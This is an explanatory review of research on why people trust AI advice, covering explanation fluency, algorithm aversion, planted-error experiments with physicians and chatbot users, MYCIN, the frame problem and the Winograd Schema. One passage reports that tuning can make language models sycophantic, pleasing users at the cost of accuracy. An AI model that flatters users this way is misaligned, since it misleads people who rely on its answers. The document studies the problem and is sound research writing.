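Participants' ratings of the explanations are better evidence that fluency misleads. When people found a reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Some of the difference in acceptance may arise because people who already believe an answer find the reasoning for it more helpful. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the trace. A different model had written that argument after the answer was produced, so the participants' feeling of insight must have come from how the text read.

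Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers to general-knowledge questions, whether those answers were right or wrong. Similarly, the Copilot users found answers with citations more trustworthy but felt no need to check the citations. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources as Copilot.

Fluency cannot explain why people trust machine output that contains no fluent prose. The advice in the photograph experiment was only a number, and the false fire alarm that led airline pilots to shut down an engine was a brief message on a display.

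### Defaults and the cost of disagreeing

Unlike the explanations so far, institutional ones can explain why people follow a machine they don't believe. Suppose a hospital's software recommends a drug dose. A nurse can accept it with one click, but to change it she has to type in a reason while three patients wait. If something goes wrong later, following the system is also easier to defend than overruling it. She might follow the recommendation while doubting it, much as Skitka's students relied on an aid that they underrated.

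*Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, reports experiments on whether people want a person or an algorithm to make a decision. Respondents tended to stick with the default, and they cared more about the relative costs and benefits of the two decision-makers than about their accuracy. Someone may therefore let an algorithm decide because it is the default or because it is cheaper, without having a view on whether it is objective. Seymour and colleagues point out that AI is becoming the easiest option for many writing tasks, now that programs such as Word have text generation built in.

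Consumers choosing for themselves have no supervisor to answer to, though, so these experiments don't test whether having to justify an override matters. Sometimes people have to justify following the machine instead. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Institutional pressure also can't explain the result of the photograph experiment, in which nobody had a boss and both groups did the same task.

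### No motives, so no bias?

The argument that a machine's output is objective because the machine has no motives relies on three further assumptions: that motives are the only source of bias, that nobody else's motives or judgments affect the output, and that an impartial output is also accurate.

Bias can arise without a motive. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight is systematically wrong, and a language model that learns from text in which a misconception is common will tend to repeat it.

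A machine's output can seem objective and still depend on other people's judgments, as the statistical model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues illustrates. The model produced a single number forecasting how successful each applicant to a business school would be. Somebody had defined success as an equal mix of grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. A school that cared about public service would have defined it differently, and the same method would then have ranked the applicants differently. Somebody also had to rate each applicant's interview and decide to include parents' education in the model's data.

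The advice in the photograph experiment was the average of 415 people's guesses. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, but both groups received the same average. Participants gave these human guesses more weight when the label drew attention to the calculation.

Human judgments enter language models through the training text and again in post-training. Palod and colleagues suspect that LLM explanations are persuasive because developers tune models so heavily to satisfy users. They cite evidence that such tuning can make models less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please the user at the expense of being right. A system with no motives can therefore still flatter people, because its developers rewarded output that people liked. Seymour and colleagues note that a model's owner may also have business or political ends, and that users often don't know whose model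 they are using because companies build a small number of models into many apps.

Impartiality doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A coin is impartial between heads and tails, but nobody would let it diagnose a patient.

People have good grounds for following a tested formula because of its record, not because it lacks motives. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 136 studies of forecasts about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Researchers had checked those formulas against known outcomes, so their record doesn't extend to chatbots.

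### Why people abandon a machine that errs

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tend to abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This pattern, known as algorithm aversion, suggests that people don't simply revere machines. In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast where business students would rank in their class, on a scale from 0 to 100. One group first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Another made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five points.

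The model's forecasts were worth an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 2.49 among people who had seen only its results and 2.63 among those who had also seen their own, compared with 3.04 and 3.17 in the other groups. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

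People who saw only the model's results had some excuse for not choosing it, since it typically missed by about 23 points and they could not know that they would do worse. But across five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model win, and as a group they were still less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. Among only those who saw the model win, the difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Vanity alone does not explain the result, because it held in a study where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

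This is compatible with algorithm appreciation, because the participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also used a task from Dietvorst and colleagues, ranking US states by airline passengers, and asked 403 people to choose between a model's estimate and a person's before seeing any results. Among those whose alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those whose alternative was their own. People seem to trust machines at first and to lose that trust quickly when they see errors. There are exceptions, such as an earlier experiment, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments to a person's after seeing the system err.

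Algorithm aversion can't be relied on to protect people from bad chatbot answers, because they may never see the errors that would put them off. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after every practice forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about visa documents gets no such feedback unless she is turned away at the border. Aversion can also turn people against good models. In the airline study, support for the model fell even though the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large.

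Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

### When people prefer the machine and when they don't

Two meta-analyses from 2025 combined hundreds of results comparing how people respond to AI and to humans. Both report the difference as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. Positive values favour the AI, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

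*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It finds that people prefer AI (d = 0.27) when they see it as more capable than humans and think the decision doesn't need to consider personal circumstances. If either condition fails, they prefer humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples of tasks where people favour AI.

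Medical advice often doesn't meet the second condition, because patients tend to think of their own case as particular. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being patients and received a recommendation about an operation. They followed it more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Logg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much weight a single expert's advice deserves, so we can't tell whether people trusted the computer too little or the doctor too much.

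Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). This aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, whereas the other meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

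The main conditions are as follows:

| | Favours appreciation | Favours aversion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | AI seems more capable than people | AI does not seem more capable | *AI aversion or appreciation?* |
| Personal circumstances | They seem irrelevant | They seem to matter | *AI aversion or appreciation?* |
| Experience | The person has not seen it err | The person has seen it err | Dietvorst and colleagues |
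| Alternative | Another person's judgment | One's own judgment (weaker appreciation) | Logg and colleagues |

Expertise also affects how people use advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts ended up less accurate than the public's. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

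People's attitudes to AI advice may also differ from how they act on it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* finds more appreciation in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" when people must decide.

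None of these averages measures how often people accept a wrong answer. Most of the underlying studies compare an AI with a human, but someone with a medical question late at night may have only a chatbot. She might act on its answer even if she would much prefer to ask a doctor.

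## What happens to judgment when a chatbot is wrong

To measure how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes, an experimenter has to know in advance which answers are wrong. Researchers have planted errors in a chatbot's output, given a chatbot hidden instructions to answer wrongly, and picked questions that a model could not answer. All of these methods make wrong answers far more common than in ordinary use. The results therefore show how people respond to errors but can't be used to estimate how often people will encounter them.

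### Three planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians diagnose cases when some of a chatbot's advice is wrong. In the summer of 2025 they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could use conventional reference works and, if they wished, read a recommendation for each case from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six.

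Three other physicians, who did not know who had received which advice, graded each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. The group with error-free advice got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed advice.

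These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the sound ones worked equally well in both groups, the whole gap comes from the three cases with wrong recommendations, where it must be about twice as large. The physicians would then have named the right leading diagnosis about 62% of the time on those cases despite the wrong advice, but missed many diagnoses that they would have made with good advice. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who named the right diagnosis had probably never seen the wrong advice.

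Every physician in the trial worked with AI, so the 14-point difference doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have without it. Good advice may have raised one group's scores as much as bad advice lowered the other's. If these physicians would have scored 73% on their own, the three good recommendations fully offset the three bad ones. The scores may also partly reflect ChatGPT's work, since a physician could take the supporting evidence and next steps from its recommendation.

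The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it can't tell us whether the 20-hour course helped. It shows only that the course did not make people immune. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test warning signals as a further safeguard.)

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague also misleads physicians, so the trial may not show an effect specific to machines. This seems right, because a physician who reads a plausible but false argument for appendicitis may start to see the case that way no matter who wrote it.

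To test whether the source of the advice matters, researchers could give other physicians the same recommendations and tell them that a colleague had written them. There would then be four groups, with error-free and flawed advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a colleague. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of the gap came from flawed advice hurting performance rather than error-free advice helping it. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points under both names, the trial by Qazi and colleagues would be evidence about bad advice in general. It would be evidence about machines in particular only if the loss were larger under ChatGPT's name.

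It is hard to predict whether ChatGPT's errors or a colleague's would do more harm, because people have given more weight to an algorithm's advice in some experiments and to a doctor's in others. The trial would have to be fairly large, because a comparison between two differences is noisier than either difference alone. With 22 physicians in each of the four main groups, the margin of error would be about 8 points. If ChatGPT's errors lowered scores by 14 points and a colleague's by 9, the researchers would probably miss the 5-point difference.

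Even a perfect version of this experiment would miss some differences between ChatGPT and a real colleague. A colleague might write two hesitant lines where ChatGPT writes a page, and no colleague is free to comment on every patient. A chatbot could mislead more physicians than colleagues do simply because physicians consult it more often. Many physicians who use the same model may also receive the same mistake, whereas colleagues tend to make different ones. The objection therefore weakens one explanation of the result much more than it weakens the concern about patients.

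### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School working paper by Shaw and Nave (2026), compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

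The first experiment had 359 participants: 121 worked alone, and 238 could use GPT-4o in a chat window as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

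Participants followed the chatbot's faulty answer on about 80% of the questions on which they consulted it, but many people give the same wrong answer unaided, so that rate overstates the chatbot's influence. Participants who worked alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong, while those with a chatbot set to err got 68.5% wrong, an increase of 14.3 points. They consulted it on about 53% of those questions, so if it made no difference on the rest, it added about 27 errors for every 100 questions on which they consulted it. That is about a third of the 80 or so on which they followed its faulty answer. In the other two-thirds, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

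The chatbot did more good than harm in this experiment. Participants were right 71.0% of the time when it was set to be right and 31.5% of the time when it was set to be wrong. With equal numbers of each, that averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. At these rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong on about 64% of the questions before people were better off without it. That threshold is high because people often get these questions wrong by themselves. If a chatbot erred on questions that its users could easily answer, it could lower their accuracy much more.

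Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. The ratings did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more faulty answers. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after each question, and people were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. Higher confidence still went with somewhat better odds of being correct, but it gave people little help in noticing that the chatbot had misled them.

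### Surrender and the calculator

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgment without evaluating it. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a defined piece of work to a tool and keeps reasoning. Someone who splits a restaurant bill with a calculator has chosen which numbers to divide, and she would notice if each share came to $900. If she photographs the bill, asks a chatbot what everyone owes and pays whatever amount it gives, she has surrendered. Shaw and Nave accept that people can sometimes do best by deferring to a system that is better than they are.

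The distinction between surrender and offloading is useful, but the experiments don't really measure it. When participants had consulted a faulty chatbot, Shaw and Nave classified each case by the final answer. They counted following the chatbot as surrender (73.2% of cases across all the experiments) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the faulty answer but still got the question wrong.

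Neither label fits very well. A participant may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, in which case she did evaluate the answer, but badly. A participant who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the problem herself has not handed over any work. The experiments recorded commission errors, and surrender is one explanation of them. Testing that explanation would require knowing what people did between reading the chatbot's answer and submitting their own, just as Skitka would have needed to know where her students looked.

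Some indirect evidence suggests that people could have evaluated the answers better than they did. In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its faulty answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. But they must have learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from trying harder.

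People in the rewarded group were still right less often when they had access to a chatbot that was set to be wrong (45.5% of the time) than when they had to answer without the chatbot (64.2%).

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Shaw and Nave expected a time limit to make people lean on the chatbot more, so in the second experiment they gave some participants 30 seconds per question. These participants consulted it on 49.9% of questions, and those without a limit consulted it on 53.9%. They followed its faulty advice about as often as the others did (72.3% against 74.6%). An analysis of all the experiments combined did find more surrender under time pressure, relative to what Shaw and Nave count as offloading.

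People who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its faulty advice. In the first experiment, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each increase of one standard deviation in trust. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so relying on the chatbot may have raised the trust they reported. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the faulty advice.

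### Giving up "I don't know"

The main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* was whether people declined to answer a question when they didn't know the answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. The model was Step 3.5 Flash, and participants did not see its name.

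In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran a replication with recorded answers, and the share of declined questions fell from 44% to 3%. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the share still fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect didn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

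The three later experiments also recorded how many answers were right. The table covers the participants who had no money at stake, and the wrong answers come from subtraction:

| Experiment | Advice | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 17.3% | 27.6% | 55.1% |
| Study 2 | On request | 1.4% | 10.0% | 88.6% |
| Study 3 | None | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| Study 3 | On request | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
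| Study 4 | None | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| Study 4 | Automatic | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |

Over these three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the chatbot to 9.2% with it. In Study 4, wrong answers rose by 53 points, of which about 33 replaced an "I don't know" and the other 20 replaced right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues highlight the lost right answers because they mean that some people gave up an answer they knew or could have worked out, rather than only using the chatbot to fill gaps in their knowledge.

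Most participants with the chatbot seem to have copied its answers. The researchers had recorded three answers to each question, 18 in all, and describe them as incorrect, but two were at least partly right. One was that the turtle is green, which the answer key accepts. The other was that the football kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* is white with blue trim, and the key accepts white. Someone who copied every answer would score about 6% or 11% on average, depending on how the graders treated the blue trim. The groups with the chatbot scored between 7.2% and 10.5%.

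The researchers asked about confidence only in Study 2. Without the chatbot, people rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 and were right 27.6% of the time, so on average they judged their own knowledge well. With the chatbot, they rated it at 75.9 and were right 10.0% of the time. People who wrote "I don't know" presumably reported low confidence, which pulled down the 29.6 average. But even if all of them had reported zero, leaving them out would raise it only to about 36.

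The measure of declining to answer is a bit loose, because Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank boxes and random typing along with "I don't know". Participants earned a base fee of only 30 pence, so some people without the chatbot may have skipped a question because they couldn't be bothered to guess. A ready-made answer removes that reason for skipping. But laziness can't fully explain the gap, because one of similar size remained when wrong answers cost people money.

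### Questions chosen to defeat the model

These figures do not measure the harm chatbots do in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the chatbot almost always got wrong. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed the one about Monica's vehicle but often answered the others correctly. If participants had copied from a chatbot that was usually right, their accuracy would have risen well above 27.5%, and the drop in "I don't know" answers would not have been a concern. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested whether those answers drop as much when the advice is usually correct.

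They also argue that the participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. From the participants' perspective, this doesn't follow. Nobody had told them that the tool was unreliable, and many had presumably used chatbots that were right about this sort of thing. If you have never seen *Momo* and a source that is usually good gives the turtle's colour as grey, it is reasonable to write down "grey". Even a confidence of 76 would be about right for a chatbot that was correct three-quarters of the time.

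The lost right answers are better evidence of a failure of judgment. Someone who would have remembered the red and white kit, but wrote "yellow" because the chatbot did, had evidence against the advice and did not use it. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias requires such evidence, so the clearest cases are these lost answers, which lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points. The answers that replaced an "I don't know" are harder to classify, because many of those participants remembered nothing they could check the chatbot against. They might have found the answer elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether anyone looked.

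### No gauge beside the answer

The commission errors in these experiments resemble those made by Skitka's students. But the aid in her study dealt with only a handful of possible events, and it sometimes gave no message. A chatbot will produce an answer about a turtle, a tropical fever or a visa, so its users seldom encounter a missing answer that might prompt them to look elsewhere.

A chatbot also tends to give reasons for its answer. These can help by giving the user something to check. Anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball will find the mistake in seconds. But the reasons come from the same source as the answer, so they don't independently confirm it. None of these experiments compared wrong advice with and without reasons, so we don't know how much the reasons contributed.

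Finally, Skitka's students could check their aid against the gauges. The physicians had reference works and the details of each case, but they had to work out which details contradicted the recommendation. For many chatbot users, the closest thing to a gauge is the answer they would have reached on their own, and they don't have one if they ask the chatbot first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians both deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment.

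## Narrow competence and common sense

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer can still ask whether the chatbot usually gets that kind of question right. With people, skill at hard tasks is a good guide to skill at easy ones. A doctor who can name the right antibiotic for cholera will also know that the patient needs fluids, so nobody thinks to ask whether she does. The same inference has been unsafe with computers since at least the 1970s, when a program that could name the antibiotic failed to mention fluids.

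### A chess program and a medical adviser

Narrow competence is strong performance on one kind of task that does not carry over to tasks people find similar or easier. The best chess programs, for example, beat every human player, but they represent only pieces, squares and moves. They can't play draughts or work out why a parent might let a six-year-old win.

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, is a less obvious case, because medicine involves much more of the world than chess does. It advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The physician typed short answers to questions about the patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results. MYCIN compared the answers with rules that each paired a pattern with an action, then recommended a course of antibiotics. The computer scientist John McCarthy reported in *Some Expert Systems Need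 Common Sense* (1983) that it scored higher than practising physicians and as high as specialists in bacterial diseases who worked in the same way.

MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered that the patient was dead, the program returned "unrecognized response". In McCarthy's best example, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

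McCarthy called such programs brittle, because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. (Researchers often call a language model brittle in a narrower sense, when an irrelevant change to the question turns a correct answer into a wrong one.) McCarthy still thought MYCIN could be useful, since he expected the physician to supply the common sense, and any physician would treat the diarrhoea. *Common Sense Reasoning* records that, in the discussion after the lecture, an audience member proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. Since MYCIN has none, both the physician and the patient would need it, and someone with cholera may be too ill to help. If the physician then deferred to MYCIN out of automation bias, nobody would notice that it had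 left out fluids.

### What "narrow" still captures

Unlike MYCIN, an LLM accepts any text, and a single model can discuss cholera, chess openings and how to play with a six-year-old. If a user described the cholera patient, the model would almost certainly mention fluids, because most writing about treating cholera does.

An AI system's competence at one task may not carry over to the next. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising chess endgames that a player can win in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but none could reliably complete the task from a single prompt, most often because the positions were invalid. In one position, it was White's turn to move and Black was already in check, which the rules of chess don't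 allow. A novice programmer might struggle to write the code for the board, but would at least make sure that the app let someone practise endgames.

This was an informal trial of one task, and Mineault and colleagues expect that newer models may not make the same mistake. They argue that AI systems do well only where training data and tests are plentiful. If so, an LLM's weak spots depend on what people happened to write down and measure, which a user is unlikely to know. MYCIN sometimes revealed its limits by returning "unrecognized response", whereas an LLM produces fluent text whether or not it can do the task well.

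### What common sense consists of

*Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and others, who define common sense as the knowledge an encyclopedia would assume its readers already have, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

Some of this knowledge consists of facts about objects and people. McCarthy pointed out that if he knocked the glass of water off his podium, everyone in the room would know that the glass would break, that it would take a fraction of a second and that the water would not splash even ten feet. They would know this without using the equations of fluid flow, which few of them could use anyway. People also know that a patient may refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces her that she needs it.

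Common sense also includes default assumptions, which people make without proof and withdraw when they learn more. If you know a friend has a car, you may decide to ask her for a ride. You drop the idea when you hear the car is at the garage, and take it up again when you hear it will be ready in half an hour. Ordinary deductive logic can't withdraw conclusions this way, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when another premise is added. To reason as people do, a program must be able to conclude that a bird can fly and then take it back on learning that the bird is a penguin.

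Finally, a person has to notice which unstated facts matter. McCarthy imagined hiring someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, although he never asked for a top, because everyone knows that birds fly away. If the builder puts a top on and the customer complains that his bird is a penguin, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned it. The builder has to think of the fact that birds fly when the order doesn't mention flying, not just when someone asks him about it.

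McCarthy divided common sense into knowledge and reasoning, but he conceded that the boundary between them wasn't firm, since one programmer may store as a fact what another builds in as a method.

### The frame problem

McCarthy had hoped since the 1950s to use logic to give programs common sense. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Given sentences about where things are and what walking and driving do, the program should deduce that the man can walk to his car and drive to the airport.

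Ten years later, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, ran into trouble with a plan that was about as simple. Suppose Ann wants to talk to Bob. She has a telephone and a phone book, Bob's number is in the book, and Bob is at home. The program has two rules:

1. If Ann looks up a number that is in the book, she will then know it.
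2. If Ann has a telephone and dials the number of someone who is at home, they will be in conversation.

The plan is to look up the number and dial it, but the program can't prove that the plan will work. Looking up the number produces a new situation, in which Ann knows the number. The second rule applies in that situation only if Ann still has a telephone and Bob is still at home. The program was given those facts only about the original situation, and it can't deduce that they remain true after Ann looks up the number.

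A programmer can add a rule saying that looking up a number doesn't move telephones or people, but she also needs similar rules for dialling, walking and every other action. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that *n* actions and *m* changeable facts might require *m* × *n* such rules. Ten actions and 20 facts could require 200 rules, nearly all of them stating that an action doesn't change a fact. The problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all is called the frame problem. One remedy they suggested was to state only what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same.

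McCarthy and Hayes also saw that the rules themselves have exceptions. Someone may have torn out the page with Bob's number, Ann may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order. Anyone can keep thinking of more exceptions, so a programmer can't exclude each one separately. They suggested rules about what *normally* happens, so that the program could conclude, unless it had information to the contrary, that the call will probably succeed. They warned that these ideas were tentative and might prove useless, but research on default reasoning later developed in much this direction.

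Philosophers have since used "frame problem" more broadly, for the question of how anyone picks out the relevant facts without first considering all the irrelevant ones. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, applies this broader sense to language models that advised walking to a car wash to get a car washed. Presuming that unmentioned things stay the same doesn't solve the broader problem, because the bird-cage builder could still fail to think of flight.

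### Cyc and the attempt to write it all down

Another approach was to supply the missing facts by hand. Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984, and *A Reasoning Hardware Platform for Real-Time Common-Sense Inference* calls it the first real attempt to catalogue common-sense knowledge. Over the following decades, the project's staff entered millions of facts and rules in a formal language that a program could reason with, concentrating on knowledge that an encyclopedia leaves out.

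*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes the results as rather unimpressive given the huge resources that went into the project, and points out that stored knowledge is of little use unless a machine can apply it to real problems. The second criticism seems more important. A larger catalogue supplies more facts and defaults, but it also gives the program more to search through before it finds the relevant fact.

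LLMs acquired much common-sense knowledge without anyone entering it, because text is full of indirect evidence about how the world works. For example, people rarely write that water spills from a dropped glass, but they often write about mopping it up.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

Researchers had expected a different order of difficulty. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* also quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as saying that programs could beat people at chess and diagnose heart attacks but "no machine yet can make a bed". In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

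Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so good that people don't notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with effort, and they mistake the effort for a sign that the task is inherently hard.

The explanation is plausible, but Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to which tasks machines will fail at. Perception was his main example of a hard problem, and Mineault and colleagues now class visual perception and face recognition among the things AI systems do best. His argument also concerns bodies more than conversation. It applies to the bird cage only by analogy, in that people fill in what a speaker left out so easily that they don't count it as a skill. The paradox is still useful as a warning that the effort a task takes a person is weak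 evidence of how hard it is for a machine.

### A test made of pronouns

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that a computer could take in writing. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. The best-known schema is this sentence:

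*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.*

In the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar allows either noun in both versions, so a reader has to know that a thing fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container. Most readers work this out without noticing that the pronoun was ambiguous.

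The paired sentences were meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun will be right about "large" and wrong about "small". Any other rule that ignores the changed word will also score 50% on average, compared with around 95% for people. Levesque also ruled out sentences in which the changed word gives the answer away. He excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant, and a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

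For some years the test looked very hard. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. Most of the other systems had been built around the specific knowledge in the published examples. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. Kocijan and others reached 72.5% in May 2019, and by November another team had reached 90.1%.

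Both 2019 systems used language models. A researcher can replace the pronoun with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase" and see which version the model scores as more probable. The researchers also trained their models further on many similar pronoun problems, roughly 44,000 of which the second team had paid online workers to write.

### What the defeat of the test showed

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped build the test, concluded that it was easy for humans and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

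One explanation is that the test contained flawed questions. Of the 273 sentences in the standard set, other researchers found 37 that simple word associations could solve. For example, one sentence is about a tree that crashes through a roof, and a system can solve it because people speak of having a roof "repaired" and a tree "removed". But a system that got those 37 right and guessed at the rest would score only about 57%, roughly what systems scored in 2018. To score 90.1%, a system must have answered at least 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%, which simple associations can't explain. Kocijan and colleagues also cite work by Elazar and others, who blamed lax scoring and leakage from the training data as well as flawed questions, and found that performance dropped significantly when they corrected for such problems.

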